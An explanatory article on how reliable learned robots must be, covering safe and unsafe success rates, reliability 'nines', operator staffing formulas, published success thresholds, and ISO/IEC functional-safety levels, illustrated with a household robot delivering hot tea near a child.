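# How reliable robots must be, and how layers of safeguards catch their errors

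## What counts as success and failure when a robot acts

Robot reliability concerns how often a robot does what it is asked to do and how much harm its failures can cause. In a traditional factory, an industrial arm repeats one programmed movement behind a fence, and engineers can predict nearly everything it will do. Newer robots run on learned models, neural networks that acquire their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. A learned model lets a robot follow instructions in everyday language in an unfamiliar room, but it also fails in ways that nobody can foresee by reading its code. Engineers therefore add safeguards, which are mechanisms outside the model that prevent, stop or limit harmful actions.

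A household robot might be given the instruction "bring the hot tea to the person in the armchair and do not pass close to the child". This sets a goal and restricts the route, but it gives no minimum distance from the child and does not require the tea to stay in the cup. Someone has to fill these gaps before anyone can count a delivery as a success or a failure.

### From the instruction to the movement

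Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the room: a cup on the counter, an armchair with an adult in it, a child on the rug, and the distances between them. The robot must then link the words of the instruction to the right objects, places and actions, which roboticists call grounding. A second cup with cold tea in it can make grounding fail. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that large pretrained models let robots recognise objects without retraining for each task, but also bring new problems of uncertainty and grounding.

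A planner, often a language model, turns the instruction into a sequence of actions. For the tea there might be six: walk to the counter, grasp the cup by its handle, lift it level, walk to the armchair along the far wall, set the cup on the side table, and let go. In Google DeepMind's current robot system, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 handles conversation with people and plans tasks lasting several minutes, while a separate model moves the body (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The planner also has to track how far the task has progressed. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that, by Google's own measurements, the model was 57.4% accurate at sorting video frames into five bands of progress and 91.3% accurate at finding the moment of a critical event, with an average distance of 0.96 seconds from that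 moment. One of its examples is when to stop pouring coffee into a cup, where a second's delay can cause a spill.

The vision-language-action model carries out each action in the plan. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, describes such a model as taking in images, language and usually the robot's own state, and generating physical actions in real time. Given "grasp the cup by its handle", it produces a stream of arm and hand movements. Some robots have no separate planner because one model turns images and an instruction directly into movement. Here, "task model" means whatever learned models choose the robot's actions, with or without a separate planner.

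Beneath the task model, a motion controller turns the intended movements into commands for individual motors and must correct them quickly as the robot sways or slips. In one humanoid robot, the layer that turns goals into whole-body movement updates 200 times per second, and the layer that executes the movement updates 1,000 times per second, according to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the manufacturer, Figure, describes the faster layer as a neural network with 10 million parameters. A motion controller can therefore be a learned model, and its place at the bottom of the stack does not make it a safety system.

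The safety system is separate from all of this. It uses readings of force, speed or distance, and it can slow the robot or cut power to the motors whatever the plan is. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety across robotics, argues that local protection against force and collision should be independent of the task model, and that the task model should not be able to override it directly. In the tea example, if one model both steered the arm and judged whether the arm was safe, a single misreading of the scene would make both the steering and the judgement wrong.

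Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 detects people nearby and can bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. This stop depends on the same model that plans the task, so it cannot replace a separate safety system. Checks by a model can also be too infrequent. *ROSA* (2026), which presents software for running robot models in factories, gives once per second as an example rate for a model that checks the scene for hazards it must interpret, such as heat near a child. At that rate, a robot walking at one metre per second travels a metre between checks. *ROSA* places the model's check alongside faster onboard protection.

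Stopping does not always end the danger, either. A fixed arm can usually just halt, but a humanoid that loses power falls over and takes the tea with it. Kim and colleagues discuss a similar task, in which a robot is carrying a hot pan across a kitchen when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would block the plan and leave the robot standing with the pan in its hand. In the design they favour, the robot keeps going if it can stay 1.0 m from the child, rather than the 0.3 m that would be enough to avoid a collision, and it slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. These distances are illustrative and not experimental results, but 1.0 m can also serve as a working definition of "close" for the tea task. Engineers use "safe state" to mean a condition that a robot can enter when it fails and in which it poses no unacceptable danger. For the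 robot carrying tea, the safe state is probably standing still after putting the cup on a flat surface out of the child's reach.

### Four outcomes

A robot attempting the tea task can succeed or fail at delivering the tea, and it can do either with or without putting anyone or anything in danger on the way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* names the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Example with the tea |
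|---|---|
| Safe success | The cup reaches the side table, and the robot stays more than a metre from the child throughout. |
| Unsafe success | The cup reaches the side table, but the robot carries it 20 cm from the child's face. |
| Safe failure | The robot cannot find the cup, leaves everything where it is and reports the problem. |
| Unsafe failure | The robot drops the cup beside the child. |

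The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the stated goal, under stated conditions and without human help. It adds safe and unsafe successes together. The safe-success rate leaves the unsafe ones out:

safe-success rate = attempts that complete the task with no unacceptable violation ÷ all attempts

A dangerous failure is one that can injure someone or cause serious damage, whether or not the robot completes its task. A robot that brushes past a child and then delivers the tea has failed dangerously, even though it would be rated a success if only deliveries were counted.

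Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, measured all four outcomes in simulation. They built 66 scenarios with hazards such as heated cookware and fragile objects near the arm's path, and recorded a violation whenever a robot crossed a hard limit on force, heat, clearance, the order of its actions or the distance between its two arms. The table gives their results for four learned models as percentages of attempts. The last two columns are sums of the others.

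| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | All successes | All unsafe attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 48 | 21 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 40 | 36 |
| DP | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 34 | 42 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 | 32 | 49 |

ACT, the weaker model, was unsafe in 54.4% of its failures and 37.5% of its successes, compared with 28.8% and 12.5% for OpenVLA-oft. In these figures, the model that succeeded more often was also safer, which might tempt a buyer to treat success as a substitute for safety.

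A model that completes more tasks is not necessarily safer. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to the scoring of two existing simulated benchmarks without changing the tasks. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, the fifteen models with success rates above 90% still broke a rule in 18 to 28% of their attempts. On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, success rates in one group of five models ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of attempts without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. When the remaining results were pooled without those five models, success and safety were correlated, but mostly because some sets of tasks are harder both to complete and to do safely. Within one set of tasks, the ranking by success was only a weak guide to the ranking by safety.

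Their definition of "unsafe" includes pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm and tilting a carried object more than 15°, a stand-in for a spill. The tilt rule suits hot tea, but the 5 mm rule counts some events that aren't dangerous, such as moving a salt shaker by a centimetre. The simulated scenes also contained no people, so these percentages are not injury rates. On a real robot arm, the same group found 4 unsafe successes among 26 successful attempts, enough to show that the problem exists outside simulation but too few to estimate its rate.

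A success rate and a danger rate don't together determine how often a robot succeeds safely. Suppose the tea robot delivers in 90% of attempts and does something dangerous in 10%. Its safe-success rate is 90% if all the danger occurs in failed attempts, but only 80% if it all occurs in deliveries. With success rate S and danger rate D, the safe-success rate can lie anywhere from S − D (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of S and 1 − D. A tester can find the exact rate by counting safe successes, dangerous successes, safe failures and dangerous failures separately.

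Counting outcomes still leaves out near misses. Lyu and colleagues traced one attempt to lift a pot in which the robot's arm spent about 40% of the time in the warning zone around a heat source but never crossed the heat limit. A tea robot that stays 1.05 m from the child all the way across the room follows a one-metre rule, but a small stumble would put it in violation.

A robot that refuses every instruction has a danger rate of zero and a safe-failure rate of 100%, but it completes no tasks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends splitting safe failures into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions. A robot is justified in halting when a child runs in front of it. If it halts because it has mistaken a teddy bear for a child, the interruption is a false rejection, meaning the robot has refused an action that was correct and safe.

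The same survey calls the goal "sustained safe success", meaning that a robot reliably completes its intended tasks while keeping risks within acceptable bounds, and continues to do so as its surroundings and equipment vary. These risks include more than collisions, and *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides them in much the same way. Physical safety concerns the scald itself. Procedural safety concerns order and preconditions, such as not opening the hand before the cup is on the table. Operational safety means not continuing to act autonomously when that is no longer justifiable, for instance after a camera has failed. Semantic safety concerns misunderstood or incomplete goals, such as a plan that omits the clause about the child. Any claim of sustained safe success holds only for a particular robot, set of tasks and set of operating conditions,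 meaning the places, objects, people, speeds and instructions it covers.

### Steps, tasks and hours

Success per step is the share of single actions, such as grasping a cup, that succeed. Success per task is the share of whole tasks, such as delivering the cup, that succeed. For an hour of operation, people usually count failures instead, regardless of how many deliveries the robot attempted.

The same robot can look quite different under the three measures. Suppose each of the six steps in the tea plan succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent, and the robot cannot retry a failed step. The chance that all six succeed is 0.99⁶, or about 94%. That robot fails about once every 17 hours at one delivery an hour, or once every 1.7 hours at ten. Another robot that succeeds at 95% of tasks is slightly better at this job than the one that succeeds at 99% of steps. Converting between the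 measures requires knowing how many steps the task has, how many tasks the robot does in an hour, and whether it can notice and repair a failed step.

It is safer to count a step as a success only if it leaves things in the condition the next step requires. Kim, Park and colleagues point out that an early error can stay dormant until a later contact. If the hand closes on the cup at a slight angle, for example, a tester may well record a good grasp, and the problem appears only when the cup touches the table.

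The rate per hour is the best measure of danger. A child in the room is exposed to the robot whenever it is moving, including when it walks back to the kitchen empty-handed. That walk isn't part of any delivery, so a rate per task would miss a collision that happened during it.

Each of these rates needs a denominator, which public demonstrations often lack. Figure has released footage of its Helix 02 robot handling dishes at a dishwasher, which the company calls the longest and most complex autonomous task by a humanoid to date. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that there is no data on error rates or on how many attempts the footage took. Without the number of attempts, we can't calculate a success rate. Human help also distorts the count. If a remote operator steers the robot round the child, the tester should log an intervention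 rather than a success, even if the tea arrives.

Engineers often express high reliability in "nines". A rate of 99% has two nines and 99.9% has three, and each further nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so it need not be whole. The differences look tiny as percentages and large as waiting times, here for a robot that makes 20 deliveries a day:

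| Success per task | Nines | Failures | Average wait between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 in 10 | half a day |
| 99% | 2 | 1 in 100 | 5 days |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 days |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 days |

LIBERO consists of four sets of tasks. The best average over all four in the comparison by Fan and colleagues is 97.9%, which is about 1.7 nines, or one failure in 48 attempts in simulation. A reliability figure also has to be given per step or per task, since three nines (99.9%) per step over six steps gives roughly 99.4% per task, or a little over two nines. A robot needs separate figures for success and for danger, because a household might put up with a missing cup of tea every five days, but hardly with a scalded child that often. How many nines each figure needs depends on how serious a failure is and how often the robot does the task.

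### The kinds of safeguard

Safeguards differ mainly in when they act. Before the robot moves, a symbolic check tests an action or plan against explicit rules about named facts, such as "the cup must stand on the table before the hand opens". A formal verifier proves whether a whole plan satisfies a specification in a formal language such as linear temporal logic, which can express "always stay a metre from the child". The proof holds only relative to a model of the room. During movement, a safety filter alters or blocks any command that would take the robot outside a defined safe region. A runtime monitor tracks the robot's behaviour and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, for example when the cup begins to tilt. Force and speed limits, brakes and power cut-offs reduce the harm from errors that the other safeguards miss. A person, on site or remote, can also step in, although *Towards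 Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human reactions are too slow for many collisions and losses of balance.

Engineers call safeguards that act in succession "layers". Each layer has a miss rate, the share of bad actions, plans or outcomes that it lets through, and layers help most when they miss different things. Kim, Chen and colleagues caution that checks built on large pretrained models may share training data with the models they check, and so may repeat their errors. Layers that share a sensor can also fail together. If the plan check, the filter and the monitor all take the child's position from one camera, a coat over the back of a chair can hide the child from all three.

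## Setting the success rate that a task needs

To set a target success rate for a task, a buyer needs to know how many attempts the robot makes in an hour, what a failed attempt costs, how long a person takes to rescue the robot, how many robots that person looks after, and whether anyone can undo the error. This target covers only useful work, and injuries need a separate, much stricter limit.

### Failures per hour and the people who clear them

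In *The 99.9% Chasm*, an article on the website of the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, Gonzalez considers a robot that picks 600 items an hour. At 95% success, it fails 30 times an hour. If a person takes two minutes to fix each failure, the robot needs a full-time attendant. The table extends the example to higher success rates.

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Rescue work per hour | Most robots one person can cover |
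|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| 99% | 6 | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 1.2 minutes | 50 |

The last column comes from dividing the hour by the rescue work that each robot causes:

robots per person = 60 ÷ (attempts per hour × failure rate × minutes per rescue)

This is an upper limit, because failures are unevenly spaced and two robots can jam at once, leaving one waiting. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes the same problem for repair robots in space, where jobs wait for a robot rather than robots for a person. It recommends planning for a load of at most about 60 to 70% before simulating the queue in detail, and warns that real repair jobs come in bursts and sometimes take far longer than average. At a 60% load, one person can cover 3 robots at 99% success and 30 at 99.9%.

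A buyer can turn the formula round to find the success rate that a given staffing level demands:

required success rate = 1 − (60 × load) ÷ (robots per person × attempts per hour × minutes per rescue)

Suppose a warehouse wants one person to look after 20 of these robots and spend 60% of their time on rescues. If each rescue takes two minutes, the robots must succeed 99.85% of the time. If a remote operator could free a robot in 30 seconds, 99.4% would be enough. Faster rescues can therefore substitute for a better model, up to a point.

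The arithmetic so far lets a robot carry on picking while its last failure waits for attention. A jammed robot has to stand still. *Operational Dosage* (2024) gives the classical name for this situation, the machine interference problem, in which machines run until they break and then wait for someone to fix them. If T is the average running time between failures, t the average rescue time and N the number of robots, the simplest version of the model gives

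share of time the person is idle, P₀ = 1 ÷ Σ [N! ÷ (N − k)!] × (t ÷ T)ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to N

average number of robots running = (1 − P₀) × T ÷ t

A robot at 99% success runs for ten minutes between failures on average. If one person attends five such robots, only about 3.6 are running at any moment, whereas if one person attends fifty robots at 99.9%, about 45 are running. These figures assume that failures occur at random and that rescue times vary widely around two minutes. Even with an attendant standing beside it, a robot at 99% would lose two minutes in every twelve, so a low success rate reduces output as well as adding to wage costs.

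*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates an operator's workload from measurements of one robot learning four manipulation tasks. The robot needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds of work on the least demanding task, and 42 seconds in 1,365 on the most demanding. Ten robots with the same needs would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, though nobody ran ten robots together. The paper notes that these averages don't limit how many alerts could occur at once or how long the waits could be.

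Operators also need breaks, which *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) includes in its own staffing formula as a share of time on duty. Robots can also relieve the operator by asking for help less often. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), a robot in difficulty decides whether to join the queue or try to manage alone. Trying alone shortens the queue but may make the problem worse, so the policy has to weigh the wait against the harm a failed attempt could do.

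### What a failed attempt costs

For some businesses, the rescue costs less than compensating the customer. Daniel Singer of Coco Robotics, which delivers restaurant food by robot, gave an example in an interview with Asplund, *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*. A company makes a dollar on each of 100 orders and refunds $50 for any order that arrives late, cold or not at all. At 98% success, two refunds wipe out the profit. At 99% the company keeps $50 of its $100, and at 99.9% it would keep $95 on average. Singer stresses that the numbers are illustrative, but the method applies generally. The highest failure rate a business can have without losing money is its profit per attempt divided by the cost of a failure, here 1 ÷ 50, or 2%.

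One robot's failure can also delay other robots' work. Zach Rash, Coco's chief executive, wants each operator to oversee at least ten robots. He says the service becomes unusable if one stalled robot delays ten other orders by five minutes. A success-rate target based only on the stalled robot's own order would therefore be too low.

The cost of a failure falls sharply if the robot can simply try again. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe an Amazon robot that packs goods into crowded fabric shelves. Human observers checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

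| Outcome | Share of attempts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | Nothing |
| Item not stowed, but still in the gripper | 9.3% | A wasted cycle of about 19 seconds |
| Item dropped on the floor | 3.8% | A person's time, sometimes a damaged item |
| Item damaged | 0.24% | The item and a person's time |
| Other defects, such as an item overhanging the shelf | 0.8% | A person's time, or trouble later |

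The robots' success rate of 86% was far below the 99.9% in the picking example, yet over March 2025 they stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. Most of the failures only caused delay, because the robot could feel that the item had not gone in, pull it back and return it to a buffer for another attempt. If the shares in the table held at 224 successful stows an hour, each robot would have about 24 of these failures an hour and leave about 13 defects. At two minutes a defect, one person could clear up after two robots at most.

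Hudson and colleagues set different targets for different failures. They expect harmless misses to continue at a rate of about 3% even in a mature system, but they say the system is commercially viable only if damage is very rare. The part of the machine that turns items to the right angle before the arm takes them has a target success rate of only 98%, because the machine can try again or send the item to a human worker.

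Their robot also shows how a target based on time alone can mislead. Elastic bands hold the goods on each shelf, and a separate arm pulls them aside. When the bands were still partly in the way, the robot went ahead because 60% of such attempts succeeded and trying took only one to four seconds more. These attempts were worthwhile for speed, but they caused 19% of the dropped items, some of which the bands catapulted back out. The team concluded that it had to change the behaviour before using the robots on a larger scale.

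Retries help less when the same conditions make the robot fail each time. Machine Design's *Physical AI Hype vs Reality* reports a claim by Vention, an automation company, that its system picks parts from deep bins with 99% success at the first attempt and retries the misses. If each retry also had a 99% chance of success, regardless of the earlier failure, only one part in 10,000 would remain unpicked after two attempts. But *The physical AI deployment gap*, an essay by the investment firm a16z, points out that failures may cluster. A robot with 95% success overall might fail half the time in the 10% of cases that are unfamiliar. One retry would cut its failure rate from 5% to 2.5% if the retry also had a 50% chance of success in those cases, compared with 0.25% if failures were independent.

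### The thresholds people state

Published targets run from 90% to above 99.9%. They come from the companies and investors already mentioned and from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose survey of what autonomous robots can do gives figures for homes and warehouses. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) proposes a pass-or-fail simulation test for industrial robots before deployment.

| Source | Work | Threshold | Grounds given |
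|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Laundry and cleaning at home | Above 90% | None for the percentage |
| Epoch AI | Warehouse picking | Above 99% | Part of the task's definition; interviews describe current systems |
| Gonzalez | Warehouse picking | 99.9% | The 600-picks example; a vendor's figure |
| a16z | Manufacturing | Above 99.9% | None |
| Asplund (Coco Robotics) | Food delivery | At least 99.9% | Illustrative profit calculation; a vendor's figure |
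| Kim | Industrial pick-and-place | At least 92% grasp success, no collisions, at most 3% drops | Safety standards, with no derivation shown |

Epoch AI argues that a household robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000, because a buyer who now pays a cleaner $175 a week would recover the cost in around two years. The calculation leaves out the time the owner spends correcting the robot, so it would give the same payback period at 80% or 95% reliability. Epoch AI therefore chose the 90% threshold rather than calculating it.

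Epoch AI included "over 99%" reliability in its description of the warehouse task. Roboticists it interviewed put the reliability of working systems above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. Those estimates describe what some robots achieve, which isn't necessarily what a warehouse needs. Epoch AI's main example is Vulcan, an Amazon robot that does the same kind of stowing as the robot in *Stow*, which succeeded in 85.9% of attempts. A threshold is of little use unless it specifies which failures count. A figure above 99% could still fit such a robot if only damage counted as failure, since 99.76% of the attempts in *Stow* damaged nothing.

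Gonzalez shows convincingly that 95% is too low for fast picking, but the example doesn't show that the target should be 99.9%. It could be 99.4% or 99.85%, depending on how long a rescue takes. Gonzalez also says that going from 90% to 99.9% cuts errors by a factor of 50. The correct factor is 100, because failures fall from 10% to 0.1%. It would be 50 if the starting point were 95%. Gonzalez also looks forward to a warehouse that runs for 16 hours without human intervention. One robot would make 9,600 picks in that time and, at 99.9%, fail about ten times. To run that long without help, it would need a success rate closer to 99.999%, or the ability to recover from nearly all its failures unaided.

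Stoppage data from conventional robot cells provide a better argument for a figure near 99.9%. They suggest that a learned robot with that success rate would interrupt production about as often as the machinery factories now accept. The Robot Report, citing research on these cells, puts the average time between stoppages at 87 minutes and the share of time a cell is working at 88%. A robot making 600 picks an hour would make 870 picks in 87 minutes, so one stoppage in that time corresponds to 99.89% success per pick. The comparison is loose because the stoppages include faults in conveyors and other equipment.

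The investors give no source for their manufacturing figure, and their example is slightly off, since 50 failures a day at 95% success implies 1,000 picks, not the thousands the essay describes. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid-robot maker Agility, is more careful. He told Machine Design that even 99% can count as failure if the remaining 1% constantly requires people to step in. His condition matters more than his percentage, because it makes the required success rate depend on how much work people must do to rescue the robot.

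ROBOGATE requires a robot to meet five limits. Besides the three in the table, its average time per attempt may be at most 1.1 times a baseline's, and its rate of missed grasps at most 1.2 times the baseline's. Separate limits make sense because, as *Stow* shows, a dropped item and a missed grasp are not equally serious. But Kim gives no calculation deriving 92% or 3% from the safety standards, and neither number depends on how fast the robot works. A robot that just passed could fail 48 times and drop 18 items an hour if it made 600 picks an hour, but at ten picks an hour it would drop one item every little over three hours.

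The limits also combine oddly. Kim's comparison controller, a conventional program without learning, succeeded in all 68 test scenarios, so it missed no grasps. If that controller is the baseline, the limit of 1.2 times its missed grasps is zero, and a single missed grasp fails the test. The 92% threshold would then leave room only for drops and timeouts. The rule against collisions is the easiest of the five to defend as a choice, since it treats any contact with the wrong object as unacceptable, but it too lacks a calculation of how many collisions a factory could tolerate.

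### Whether homes need more or less than factories

Epoch AI argues that a home robot's speed and per-task reliability matter less than a wide range of abilities and robustness to change. A robot that takes five times as long as a person can still be useful if it works while the owner is out, and a badly folded towel does little harm. Gonzalez disagrees, arguing that a household would get rid of a robot that spilled hot coffee on the carpet once in ten attempts.

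A robot that attempts fewer tasks can manage with a lower success rate. Suppose a household robot attempts three tasks an hour with 90% success, and a remote operator needs five minutes for each rescue. Each robot then creates 1.5 minutes of work an hour, so one operator could cover up to 40 robots, ignoring queues. The warehouse robot makes 200 times as many attempts, so it would need 99.95% success to reach the same ratio if each rescue also took five minutes. This only works for failures that an operator can repair remotely, which excludes damage such as a coffee stain.

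Without a remote service, the owner does the rescuing. A robot saves its owner time overall only if

success rate > minutes lost per failure ÷ (minutes saved per success + minutes lost per failure)

If folding a load of laundry takes 20 minutes and a botched load takes five extra minutes to sort out, a robot breaks even, saving as much time as it loses, at 20% success. If fetching a coffee takes two minutes and cleaning a spill off the carpet takes 30, it breaks even at about 94%. At 90%, ten coffees would save 18 minutes and add 30 minutes of cleaning. These durations are invented, and few people would pay for a robot that merely broke even, but they show why Epoch AI and Gonzalez reach different answers. Epoch AI's figure is about laundry and cleaning, where the owner can usually put a failure right, while Gonzalez's example is a spill. A household that orders ten hot drinks a day and will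 tolerate one spill a year needs 99.97% success on that task, more than the 99.9% that Gonzalez asks of a warehouse.

Any given success rate is also harder to reach in a home. A factory can control the lighting, choose the containers and keep people out of the way, while a home has children, pets and toys on the floor. Epoch AI observes that owners also won't want to retrain a robot whenever they buy new pans. As an illustration, a16z suggests that a robot that succeeds 95% of the time in a laboratory might succeed 60% of the time in unfamiliar surroundings. A 90% success rate across every customer's kitchen could therefore be harder to reach than 99.9% in a single warehouse cell.

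The people in a home also affect the success rate. A robot that stops whenever a child comes near will finish fewer deliveries, so a buyer who demands a very high completion rate gives the manufacturer a reason to make it stop less readily. A household can avoid this by accepting late or abandoned deliveries as ordinary failures and setting a much tighter limit on spills.

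## Setting the tolerable rate of dangerous failures

A household can decide for itself how many late or missing cups of tea it will accept. Safety engineers use a stricter procedure, called risk assessment, for scalds. They estimate how often a machine would hurt people without safeguards, decide what rate is tolerable, and choose safeguards that reduce the rate to that level.

### Assessing the risk

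Under ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, the assessor first defines the machine's limits, which include where it will work, what it will do and who will be nearby. For the tea robot, these might be a living room, drinks at up to 80 °C and a child who plays on the floor. The assessor then lists the hazards. The robot could spill tea on someone, walk into them, trap a finger between its hand and the table, or fall over. It could also leave the cup within the child's reach, which is dangerous even though no part has broken.

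For each hazard, the assessor estimates how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the control systems that protect people from machines, includes a guide that reduces each estimate to one of two options. The combination determines the "performance level" the protection needs, from a (least demanding) to e (most demanding). The ratings below are illustrative.

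| Hazard | Injury | Exposure | Avoidance | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm tea spills on an adult | Slight | Rare | Possible | a |
| Hot tea spills on the child | Serious | Rare | Scarcely possible | d |
| An 80 kg robot falls on the child | Serious | Frequent | Scarcely possible | e |

The guide classes exposure as "rare" if it happens no more than once every 15 minutes and takes up no more than 5% of the operating time. Twenty deliveries of two minutes each take up 4% of a 16-hour day, so exposure to the hot tea is just within the limit. At three minutes each, they would take up 6%, and the scald would need level e as well. A two-legged robot can fall whenever it is standing, so exposure to a fall is frequent however few drinks the robot carries.

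ISO 12100 also sets the order in which designers should reduce a risk. They change the design first, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on warnings only for what remains. They would therefore put a lid on the cup first, then add a spill monitor, and only then a label telling parents to keep the child away.

### Counting the injuries

These ratings don't show how many people the robot will hurt. A simple formula gives an estimate:

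harm rate = attempts × failure probability × chance that a failure is harmful × miss rate of the safeguards

Suppose the robot serves 20 drinks a day and would spill 1% of them. Suppose also that 2% of those spills would hurt someone, and that the safeguards miss 10% of the harmful spills. All four numbers are invented.

- Drinks per year: 20 × 365 = 7,300
- Spills without safeguards: 7,300 × 0.01 = 73
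- Injuries without safeguards: 73 × 0.02 = 1.46
- Injuries with safeguards: 1.46 × 0.1 = 0.146

One household would have an injury about every seven years and might well blame bad luck, but a thousand households would have 146 injuries a year. Fleets could soon be much larger. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) cites an official forecast that China would produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If 100,000 robots served tea at this harm rate, they would injure 14,600 people a year.

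The tester has to measure the 1% and the 2% with the safeguards switched off. If the spill monitor was already preventing spills during the test, multiplying by its miss rate would count its benefit twice. The formula also assumes that the safeguards catch harmful spills as often as harmless ones. That assumption fails if, for example, the monitor's camera doesn't cover the floor and so misses the spills that land on a child. For a hazard that doesn't depend on deliveries, such as a fall, the formula uses hours of operation instead of attempts, and failures per hour instead of the failure probability.

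No formula can determine what harm rate is tolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested limits on the annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It has suggested an annual risk of 1 in a million as a level that most people would regard as negligible. Scalds are more common than deaths and usually less serious, so a manufacturer would need a separate limit for them. Suppose it chooses 0.01 injuries per robot per year, or one per 100 robots. Without safeguards, the rate is 1.46 injuries per robot per year, so the safeguards may miss at most 0.01 ÷ 1.46, or about 0.7%, of harmful spills. A miss rate of 10% is well above that limit.

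The manufacturer could close the gap by lowering any of the four factors, because halving any one halves the harm, but some factors cost much more to lower than others.

| Change | Main cost | Injuries per robot per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.146 |
| Serve half as many drinks | Less useful robot | 0.073 |
| Halve the spill rate to 0.5% | More training data, engineering and testing | 0.073 |
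| Use a lid and cooler tea, so that 0.2% of spills hurt someone | A lid and a few minutes' wait | 0.0146 |
| Add a safeguard that catches 90% of what the first misses | Another sensor and its upkeep | 0.0146 |
| Use the lid, the cooler tea and the extra safeguard | Both of the above | 0.00146 |

The lid and the cooler tea are probably the easiest change. They reduce the danger as much as cutting the spill rate from 1% to 0.1%, which would require an extra nine of reliability from the learned model. They still leave the robot slightly above the limit of 0.01, so it would need another improvement. The extra safeguard would be enough, provided it doesn't miss the same errors as the first one.

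### Performance levels and integrity levels

Some of these safeguards depend on electronics and software, which can also fail. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. A safety function is a single protective job, such as stopping the arm when someone comes within a metre, and includes every part needed for that job, from the sensor to the brake. ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function partly by its hourly rate of dangerous failure. Under this standard, a failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect people, even if no one is in danger at the time.

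IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) instead. The two scales correspond as follows:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures of the safety function per hour | Average time between them, running continuously | Related integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years | None |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years | SIL 1 |
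| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years | SIL 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years | SIL 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years | SIL 3 |

SIL 4 is ten times stricter than SIL 3 and has no corresponding performance level. For functions that act no more than once a year, IEC 61508 has a separate scale based on the chance of failure each time they are needed. The tea robot's spill monitor would have to act about 73 times a year, so the hourly scale applies.

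At the upper limit for level d, a thousand robots running continuously would have about nine dangerous failures of a given safety function each year. Such a failure hurts someone only if a hazard arises before the robot or its owner detects the failure.

A high level requires more than a low failure rate. Brandt writes in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that level e also requires redundancy, fault-tolerant designs, certified components and continuous oversight of development. He is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, whose robot arms compete with humanoids for some work. He adds that industry has met these requirements for decades, but for narrowly defined uses.

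ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies functional safety to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. The 2011 edition generally required level d and a design in which no single fault could disable the protection. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed and position, with less strict requirements for small, slow and weak robots. It also includes earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, such as limits on the force and pressure of contact.

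The MR-1, an arm that works without a fence, is certified to the standard's first part. Its manufacturer, Mantis Robotics (2026), says that it has 47 safety functions, all certified to level d, and that it adjusts its speed when its sensors detect something nearby. The certificate covers those safety functions and is no evidence that the arm will pick up the right part. Conversely, a tea robot could deliver 99.99% of drinks correctly and have no certified safety function.

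### When a learned model does the protecting

The hourly rate in ISO 13849-1 mainly reflects random hardware faults, such as a sensor that burns out. The standard deals with design errors through rules on specification, review and testing. Those rules assume that engineers can write down exactly what the software should do. Nobody can write down what a child looks like from every angle, under a blanket or half behind a sofa, so engineers train a neural network to recognise one.

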